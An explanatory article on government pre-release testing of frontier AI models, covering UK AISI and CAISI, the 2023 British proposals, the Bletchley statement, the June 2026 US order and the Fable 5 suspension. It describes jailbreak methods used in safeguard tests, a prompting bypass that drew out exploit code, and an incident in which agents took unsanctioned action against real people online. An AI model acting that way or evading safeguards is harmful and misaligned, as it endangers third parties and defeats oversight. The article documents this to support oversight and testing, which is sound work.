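# Government testing of frontier AI models before public release

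## Frontier models, stages of release and kinds of test

In government testing of frontier AI models, a state body examines new and highly capable AI systems before the public can use them. The practice dates from 2023, when the British government set up a task force on advanced AI. The best-known testers are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department. They test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, whether its safeguards work, and how it behaves when no human directs each step. They work mostly by agreement with the companies that make the models.

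### The models and their makers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft contracts, write software and plan experiments, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. A model is no longer a frontier model once newer ones surpass it. OpenAI's o1 was at the frontier in December 2024, when the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint test of it, but two years later it is far behind.

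Few companies can pay for the computing power that a frontier model needs. The developers, the companies that train these models and decide whether to release them, are mostly American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (more recently SpaceXAI). Chinese developers are behind, but the gap is shrinking. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

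A tester has to choose which models to test before it has measured them. In its first year, UK AISI chose models partly by the amount of computation used to train them, since more computation tends to produce a more capable model. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that this rule could miss other risky systems.

### The testing institutes

The institutes have changed names, so older documents refer to them differently. UK AISI belongs to the British science department. It began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and within months became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. It has been the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025. CAISI started in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology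 (NIST), and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged its job to be more or less the same under the new name.

In autumn 2026 the American centre changed its name again, to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, also from 2023, brings companies, academics and non-profit groups together to evaluate models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count organisations like UK AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

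### From training to published weights

A model can pass through five stages, and the developer's control over it decreases along the way. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make it up. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The model's safeguards are these refusals and the filters and account controls that the developer builds around it.

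The company's own staff use the model next, and this stage matters more than it once did. In late November, UK AISI's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before release, and may never release some of them. According to Inc. Russia's account of the letter, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Much of the letter's data comes from the developers' own estimates, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Harm can also begin at this stage. In a statement quoted in Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, UK AISI said that capable agents in an internal research setting may act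 beyond what anyone authorised.

The next stage is release to trusted partners, organisations outside government that get a model before its general release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to such partners at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities, and released it to everyone on 9 July 2026.

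The public usually gets access to a frontier model through a service, with customers sending requests over the internet to computers that the developer controls. The model's weights stay on those computers, so the developer can watch for suspicious accounts, tighten a filter quickly or withdraw the model.

Publishing the weights ends that control. Anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Safeguards then offer little protection, because users can train them away. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in 2023 that researchers had already removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it (giving it a small amount of extra training). OpenAI could at least monitor customers who fine-tuned models on its own service, but nobody can monitor a copy on someone else's machine.

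### What a tester can examine

A tester can examine a model's capabilities, how well its safeguards work, and how it behaves when left to act alone. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

In one capability test, published on 1 December 2026, UK AISI staff asked three OpenAI models to find a way to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The staff had built the network, reviewed its security design and planted no deliberate way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error started the models deeper inside the network than the staff intended, though without login credentials, so the runs are better evidence of what a model can do once inside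 than of whether it can break in from outside.

The staff had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not describe the products customers use. The staff switched the safeguards off because a capability test is meant to find out what an attacker could do with a model if its safeguards failed.

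In a safeguard test, the tester leaves a model's protections on and tries to get past them. If a developer has trained a model to refuse help with growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, the tester rewords the request, breaks it into innocent-looking pieces, or wraps it in a story, and records which attempts get through. The developer can then repair the gaps. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the purpose as finding and fixing weaknesses before a system is in wide use. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found.

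Behaviour is harder to test, because the tester wants to know what a model does without being asked. UK AISI found its clearest case by accident, during a test of capability. In July 2026 it ran a single cyber challenge 122 times across several models, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of those runs an agent (a model that carries out a chain of actions by itself) took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute learned of this only because its security team noticed odd data transfers, and it has since said that active monitoring would have caught it sooner.

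The same difficulty arises in more routine tasks, such as booking a flight. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the evaluation of agents, gave this example in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A tester who checks only whether the booking went through can miss a serious mistake along the way, so the tester has to read every step the agent took.

UK AISI also studies effects on society that fall outside these headings, such as manipulation and bias. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government expected to do some of this work after release, when data on real use would exist. CAISI has a narrower remit on societal effects. NIST directs it towards "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also has it assess foreign models for hidden backdoors and malign influence.

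### How the tests work

The AI Security Institute describes four methods, which differ mainly in how much human labour they take. In an automated test, the model answers a long set of questions and a second language model marks the answers against a rubric written by specialists. Staff calibrate the second model's marks against human scores. In an agent test, the model gets software tools and a task with many steps. The institute makes heavy use of a format called "capture the flag", in which staff hide a marker somewhere in a target computer system and the model passes if it finds it.

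In expert red teaming, a specialist works with the model for an extended session. The specialist may work through the steps of a fixed scenario, such as a particular crime, or may give the model a loose goal ("make a lot of money" is the institute's example) and see how far it gets. In an uplift study, some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others use existing tools such as internet search. The uplift is the difference in performance between the groups. These studies are slow and expensive, but they show whether a model that scores well on an automated test also helps people with real tasks. The institute advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

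Time before a release is short, so the institute planned its testing in three tiers. Light automated testing takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If the results are worrying or surprising, staff spend another week or two testing by hand. A large jump in capability leads to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several more weeks. All three tiers in sequence would take well over a month. The institute called this scheme an ideal it was still working towards.

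### Government pre-release testing and its neighbours

In pre-release testing, someone outside the team that built a model examines it before the public can use it. Government pre-release testing is done by a state body, and official documents usually call it "pre-deployment" testing. The trusted-partner stage still counts as before release because ordinary customers do not yet have access. The testing produces findings, not a permit. The UK government stated at the outset that its institute would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions.

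Developers start testing their own models during training, earlier than anyone else can. They know the models best, but they also have a product to sell. Most testing took place inside the companies in 2023, when the British government complained that outsiders could not verify the results. Private evaluators are independent firms and non-profit groups that test with a developer's cooperation, often before release and with much the same methods as a government institute. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted these evaluators' work, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or do without them.

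An audit examines the company, using records and staff interviews to learn whether it ran the tests it had promised, guarded its model weights and followed its own rules when it decided to release. It cannot replace a test, because a company with good procedures can still have a dangerous model. The terms are not always used this way, though. The companies that signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 committed to internal evaluations, external audits and board oversight, which TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* lists as separate items. But according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the auditors' task under the accord is to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which sounds much like testing the model.

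Tests of released models use the same methods as pre-release tests, but they come too late to inform the first decision to release. They remain useful because a released model keeps changing. The AI Security Institute names several reasons to test again: new tools such as web search, fine-tuning for a specialist field, and outsiders' discovery of better ways to draw out a model's abilities. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the agreements CAISI announced with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI each cover both testing before deployment and assessment after it.

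An imaginary model, Kestrel, shows where each kind of examination would fall.

| Month | Stage | Who examines what |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | Training | The developer tests unfinished versions of Kestrel (developer's own tests) |
| May | Use inside the company | The developer carries on testing; an outside firm gets two weeks with the model (private evaluation) |
| June | Use inside the company | A state institute tests a near-final version with its safeguards off (government pre-release testing) |
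| July | Trusted partners | Twenty companies start using Kestrel; the institute attacks its safeguards (government pre-release testing) |
| August | Public access through a service | Customers sign up; the institute publishes its findings |
| October | Public access through a service | The developer adds web browsing; the institute tests Kestrel again (post-release test) |
| November | Public access through a service | An auditor reviews the developer's records from January onwards (audit) |
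| The next March | Published weights | Any institute, university or hobbyist can test Kestrel without asking (post-release test) |

Real releases are less orderly. UK AISI's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra appeared about two weeks after OpenAI put the model on general sale. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had tighter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Some developers skip most of the stages. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and anyone could already download the model when CAISI assessed it.

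## The British proposals of 2023

UK AISI grew out of a task force that ministers first set up to help Britain use AI. They announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, in a review of foreign and defence policy, and gave it £100 million on 24 April. ("Foundation model" was then a common name for a general-purpose model.) According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would pay for infrastructure and public-service procurement, and ministers expected to launch the first pilots in public services within six months. They wanted "sovereign" national capabilities and cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth.

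Safety was part of this plan, but mostly as a way to encourage adoption. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, expected safe and reliable models to give businesses and the public the confidence to use them. The announcement contains nothing about examining a company's model before release.

### From adoption to safety research

The emphasis changed on 18 June, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018 and had argued in the Financial Times for slowing down what he called the race to God-like AI. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus for the months before a global summit that Britain would host later that year. Ministers gave Hogarth delegated authority to act quickly, on the model of the unit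 that had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. He reported directly to Donelan's department and to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak.

Ministers also wanted the research to inform "international guardrails", including shared standards and infrastructure, but they did not describe the infrastructure. By then, the leading companies had promised the task force early or priority access to their models.

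On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Twelve days later, ministers told Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023). Three of the seven members of its new advisory board were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Ministers still expected the task force's staff to pursue its older purpose of finding uses for frontier models in the public sector.

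### Three designs from outside government

While the government was working out what its task force was for, three groups outside it proposed quite different jobs for the British state.

*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, suggested the most modest design, a voluntary pilot in which developers would report to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a government policy unit. Officials would mainly read what developers sent them. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, published the proposal, which drew on interviews with civil servants, think-tank researchers and developers' staff.

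A developer would file a "training run report" on any model that used an especially large amount of computing power or had especially general abilities. It would add to the report before and during training, and before and after release. The report would cover the developer's own evaluations and their results, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and the computing power behind the model, including the type, number and location of the chips. Officials would use the evaluations to learn what a new model could do, and the computing figures to help forecast what later models might do. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted developers to submit the reports at least a month before training and again a month before release. They thought a policy manager and two specialists could run the scheme.

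Mulani and Whittlestone were writing in the week that three developers promised the government early access to their models, and they doubted that access alone would be enough. A developer's report could include evaluations that officials did not yet have the skill to run, and facts that nobody can learn by using a model. It could also reach officials before the model was finished. But they worried that, under their reporting scheme, a developer that expected to report alarming results might prefer not to look for them. They therefore suggested that the government promise limits on how it would use the information, and perhaps offer some protection from liability.

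The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, wanted the state to do the research itself, in a national laboratory with the working name Sentinel. The laboratory would develop ways to interpret and control advanced models, test the most capable ones and advise governments on future developments. The institute argued that nobody yet understood these models well enough to write fixed rules for them, so regulators and researchers had to work together unusually closely. Sentinel would keep some of its tests secret so that developers could not train future models on them.

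All this would cost a lot. For comparison, the Tony Blair Institute cited DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google's other AI team. The task force had £100 million to start with. The institute argued that funding nothing would be better than funding a laboratory too small to matter globally.

Under the proposal, Britain would launch the Sentinel laboratory alone and invite allies to join, much as countries outside the EU can join its Horizon Europe research programme. Within five years, Sentinel would act as an international regulator, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. At first, developers would voluntarily pledge to hand over their code. Later, international legislation could make membership compulsory for large companies, and participating governments could refuse to buy a powerful model until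 Sentinel had evaluated it. The Tony Blair Institute saw an opening for Britain because it thought that the EU lacked the technical community and expected the US government to hesitate over public-sector research, a prediction that proved wrong within the year.

Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed the strongest powers in *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (July 2023). Under its plan, the task force would audit developers, inspect their premises and track who was using large amounts of computing power. It would also have a legal right to request a halt to a training run. Companies operating in Britain would register their largest runs in advance. The plan would set two thresholds for the total number of calculations in a training run. Runs above the lower threshold would face close monitoring and regular audits, and runs above the higher one would be illegal unless the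 government later relaxed the ban.

Conjecture wanted these powers because it thought testing had serious limits. Evaluators find only the abilities that their prompts bring out, so passing a test does not prove that a model is harmless. A ban on release also leaves the developer with a finished model, which could still be used internally, stolen, or released in another country. Conjecture therefore wanted evaluators to test models during training, and the task force to commit to ending the training run if a model failed. UK AISI's directors now also worry about internal use.

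Conjecture wanted the task force to help other countries set up their own. It also hoped for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run jointly. The plan, based on an idea of Hogarth's, would move research on powerful autonomous systems from private firms to a secure site under multinational supervision.

| Design | Task | Powers | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
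| Information-sharing pilot | Read developers' reports and advise the rest of government | None; developers take part by choice | British, with possible links to foreign and UN offices later |
| Sentinel | Research, test and learn to control advanced models | Voluntary pledges, then compulsory membership and evaluations if other countries agree | A British laboratory that allies join, growing into an international regulator |
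| Stronger task force | Audit developers, monitor training and inform the public | Compulsory registration, inspections, requests to halt training and a default ban on the largest runs | Companies operating in Britain; help for foreign task forces; a multinational research site |

### From an "international offer" to a British institute

The government's own international plans were much vaguer. In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly*, delivered on 22 September, Dowden (2023) hoped that the task force would become a "permanent institutional structure, with an international offer". He did not explain the offer, which could have meant advice to other governments, tests on their behalf, or an invitation to join.

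The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Independent, understood Dowden to be suggesting that the task force could develop expertise to offer internationally. Other parts of the speech fit this modest reading. Dowden said it was important to build testing capacity in "liberal, democratic countries", in the plural, and argued that only nation states could reassure people about the gravest national security threats. The official summit objectives, which ministers had set out for Parliament three days earlier, called for a process of international collaboration and listed model evaluation as one possible subject for joint research, but did not include a new body.

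The plan for an institute reached the press before ministers announced it. Politico, citing five people familiar with the government's plans, reported that Sunak would present a roadmap for an AI Safety Institute to "like-minded countries" and executives from the leading companies on the second day of the summit. The institute would help governments evaluate the national security risks of frontier models, and it might grow out of the task force. The Guardian saw a draft summit agenda that also included the institute.

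A body that helps governments could belong to one state or to several. In a public post on 3 October, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit and the task force's vice-chair, denied that the aim was a single new international institution. His post is better evidence of the government's position than the anonymous accounts, because he was helping to run the preparations and wrote under his own name.

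Some coverage still referred to an international body. Alvarez Pineiro (2023), in *Downing Street to pitch AI Safety Institute at global summit*, reported on 11 October that Donelan had suggested a permanent or even international structure. The article does not quote Donelan, and its wording is so close to Dowden's at the United Nations that it may credit the wrong minister. A government spokesperson in the same article mentioned only talks on how countries and companies could collaborate to evaluate frontier models.

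Sunak announced the institute in a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit. He promised that its work would be "made available to the world", according to Tech Monitor, and argued that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security.

### Two institutes at Bletchley Park

The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. That day the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a separate American institute, which later became CAISI. According to Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes*, the institute would provide environments for testing the risks of frontier models, help NIST set standards for security and testing, and write technical guidance for regulators on subjects such as the watermarking of AI-generated content.

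In a speech to the summit, Raimondo accepted that global problems needed global solutions but added that "we will compete as nations", according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit" and called their timing insensitive. A British official, however, said that the Americans had told London months earlier that they would open their own institute, and that the two governments had planned for the announcement to coincide with the summit. Sunak welcomed the American institute and said he had wanted the two to work closely together.

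The Guardian reported that some British officials had instead hoped other countries would strengthen the British task force, so that it could test new models from around the world before public release. The American announcement would have made that less likely, because most of the leading developers were in the United States.

It is hard to say how seriously to take this report. The officials are unnamed, and ministers did not propose any such arrangement in their announcements of April, June, September or November. Clifford's post does not quite contradict the report, because he ruled out a new international institution, and a British task force with foreign support would not have been one. The British official's account to Bloomberg is harder to reconcile with it. If the British government had known for months that the US government would build its own tester, then the hopeful officials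 either did not know or expected the British body to test American models anyway. Some officials probably did want a single tester for the world's models, but there is no good evidence that the government ever adopted this as policy.

Sunak launched the British institute on 2 November. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes a national body with foreign partners, although it calls the institute a "global hub". The institute would test new models, including open-source ones, before and after release. It had agreed to work with the American institute and to build evaluation tools with the government of Singapore. Ministers announced no role for other countries in running or funding the institute.

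Other governments responded politely, but in the statements that the UK government published, none offered to leave its testing to the British. Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute and looked forward to exploring cooperation. France promised to take part by mobilising existing French and European AI safety programmes, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments would not mean much without more accountability. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* judged that other countries had humoured Britain's hopes of global leadership as much as they had embraced them.

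The launch also split up the old task force. Its safety research and evaluations went to the new institute. The science department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capabilities, which had been central in April, as policy functions. The UK government said in the founding paper that the institute was not a regulator.

Of the three outside designs, Sentinel was the most like the institute, though the institute was smaller. It was a public body that would do its own research and test models directly, but ministers had published no plan to turn it into an international regulator. It also lacked the power to stop a training run, which Conjecture had thought essential.

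### The statement on safety testing

On the same day, a smaller group of governments and companies met to discuss testing. The UK government chaired the session and wrote a summary of it, *Safety Testing* (2023). The document lists participants, not signatories, and is not a treaty, though press accounts often call it an agreement.

The participants were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had joined 27 other countries in signing the broader Bletchley Declaration on AI risks on the first day but did not attend the second (Quartz, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*).

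In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the outcome a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together to test new models before release, but the commitments in the text are worded more cautiously.

| Who | What they accepted or planned | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | Rigorous assessment of new models' potential risks, before and after release | They acknowledged that this was critical |
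| Developers | Devising and running safety tests, reducing risks and fixing vulnerabilities | They acknowledged a responsibility, with no deadline or minimum standard |
| Governments | Seeing that outsiders evaluate the frontier models developed in their own countries | They recognised an "increasing role", under their own laws |
| Governments | Investing in public-sector testing and safety research | They planned to, "depending on their circumstances" |
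| Governments | Sharing results with other countries where a model will be in use | They planned to, where they could do so safely, securely and appropriately |
| Governments | Exchanging staff, collaborating on research and developing shared methods and standards | They planned to explore or work towards these, with standards to follow "in due course" |
| United Kingdom | Having its evaluations ready for the next generation of models, and helping other countries build their own capability | It stated that it would do both |

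No company promised in this text to give a specific model to a specific government, or to delay a release until a government had finished its tests. Sunak separately welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's access to their models, but he gave no terms. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, and The Independent said it was unclear how much power the British institute would have to stop a release. The statement is best read as voluntary, because the participants only acknowledged responsibilities and described plans, and the text contains no penalty for ignoring them.

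Even so, the governments of ten countries and the EU had accepted that they had a role in seeing that outsiders tested new models, and the developers present had agreed to the same principle. The UK government described this as a move away from leaving safety to the companies alone, which fairly describes the principle but not yet what happens in practice.

In the statement's most consequential passage, governments accepted a role in the external evaluation of models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten companies at the session were American, so the US government had the clearest responsibility for most frontier models. Countries that only use the models kept responsibility for protecting their citizens against critical risks, and could expect to see test results where sharing was safe. Britain could therefore go on testing American models with the developers' consent, but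 the statement did not make it the tester for other countries.

The "international offer" most clearly took the form of the promised help for other countries. By the following May, according to its *Fourth progress report*, the AI Security Institute had announced a partnership with a new Canadian counterpart and an office in San Francisco, close to many of the developers. It had also published its first technical blog post on its evaluations. Sunak had promised that the process would be ready to assess the next generation of models before their release, but the results in that post came from models that were already public.

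## How much power a government tester has over a release

At Bletchley Park, governments accepted a role in testing new models but did not settle what they could do if they disliked the results. There are five degrees of power a government can have over a release, from reading the developer's reports to forbidding the release. To see how they differ, suppose the developer of an imaginary model called Kestrel plans to release it to the public in August, and tests in June show it can break into hospital networks.

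| Power | What the government can do | What Kestrel's developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving results | Read the developer's reports of its own tests | Decide what to test for, and release Kestrel in August |
| Testing by invitation | Test Kestrel itself, if the developer agrees | Decline, set the terms, or release Kestrel before the tests finish |
| Right to test | Demand access, and penalise the developer for refusing | Release Kestrel in August, whatever the tests find |
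| Right to delay | Hold back the release for a limited time | Release Kestrel once the time runs out |
| Right to refuse | Forbid the release until it is satisfied | Repair Kestrel and try again, appeal, or give up |

A government that can only read results or run tests has to persuade the developer to act on the hospital finding. It may well succeed, since the developer has a reputation to protect and could be sued. A right to delay release gives the hospitals time to repair their systems and the developer time to repair Kestrel. Only a right to refuse release lets the government keep the model from the public for as long as it chooses.

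A right to test a model is different from a right to refuse its release. A law can require a developer to submit to tests and still leave the release decision to the developer. It can also require reports without giving officials access to the model. Powers over a model already on sale are a separate matter, since a government may be able to withdraw a product that it had no power to stop from launching.

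### Existing arrangements

Receiving test results is the weakest of these powers, and President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required some companies to provide them. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros) had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model weights, and what its own red-team tests had found. The order gave officials no right to run their own tests on the models. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

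NIST has obtained access to some models through voluntary agreements with their developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let NIST's new institute, now called CAISI, examine major new models before and after their public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

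British testing also depends on developers choosing to provide access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, which had tested the company's earlier models before release. The institute had no legal power to require access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

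The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to launch a model. The duties apply to models on the European market, so the Commission will probably use its strongest powers after release.

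China's government comes closest to having a right to refuse a release. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the mainland public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials examine the service before they accept the filing, so in practice the requirement is hard to distinguish from licensing, although the rules describe it as filing.

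China has strong power over releases, but it uses that power mainly to address different concerns from those of UK AISI and CAISI. Its assessments deal largely with what a model tells its users, including political content that the state forbids. A model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The rules also exempt developers that do not serve the mainland public, so they do not by themselves prevent a Chinese company from publishing model weights for use abroad.

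### The US order of June 2026

The Trump administration was late to take up pre-release testing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software vulnerabilities. Lawyers writing on Mondaq say that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reshaped the administration's approach to AI. Some officials wanted early access for national security reasons, while others feared that safety reviews would slow American companies.

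In May, a draft executive order offered the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some people in industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. The White House abruptly cancelled a signing planned for 21 May. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, from a single unnamed source, that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks got the window cut to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

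Section 3 of the order, which appears in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the testing scheme. It begins with a classified benchmark that tests a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security develop the benchmark. War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The three departments consult White House officials and the Commerce Department, which takes part through NIST. The May draft had left Commerce out of the consultation.

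A model that passes a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order seems to let the director both choose the threshold and decide whether each model is covered, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it that way. The order contains no public definition of a covered model, and the think tank IAPS regarded the definition as one of the most consequential questions left to the agencies.

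A developer that wants to take part can ask whether a model is covered while it is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". These partners, such as power grid operators and banks, would use the early access to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

Under the order, the 30-day window comes before the developer gives the model to other companies, although press accounts often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If Kestrel's developer planned to give the model to twenty companies on 1 July and to the public on 15 August, the government's access could begin on 1 June, about eleven weeks before the public's. The order sets no minimum period, so a developer could hand the model over for only five days. It also doesn't require the developer to wait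 for the results.

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The lawyers on Mondaq note that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. A bank with early access to a powerful model has an advantage over one without it, so officials gain some influence over competition between private companies as well as over security.

Under the final clause of the order's Section 3, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The White House added in a social media post, quoted by Newsday, that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". As written, the order provides for voluntary testing and gives the government a say in who gets the model first.

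A dangerous model could escape examination in several ways. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part, that officials may define covered models too narrowly, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The order's benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

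The clause against licensing limits only what officials may set up under section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that federal agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own staff who were not citizens. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

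Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Prompted this way, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one.

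Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If the company's tests were sound, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get from weaker models.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. It says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government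 standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary also confirmed the lifting of the controls.

The government stopped Fable 5 when it was already on sale, so the case does not fit any of the five degrees of power over a release. It still matters for judging them, because Anthropic had taken part in invited testing and this gave it no assurance that it could keep the model on sale. In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations attacked the model's safeguards, as part of a programme that took thousands of hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But three days after launch, the Commerce Department acted because of a much narrower bypass.

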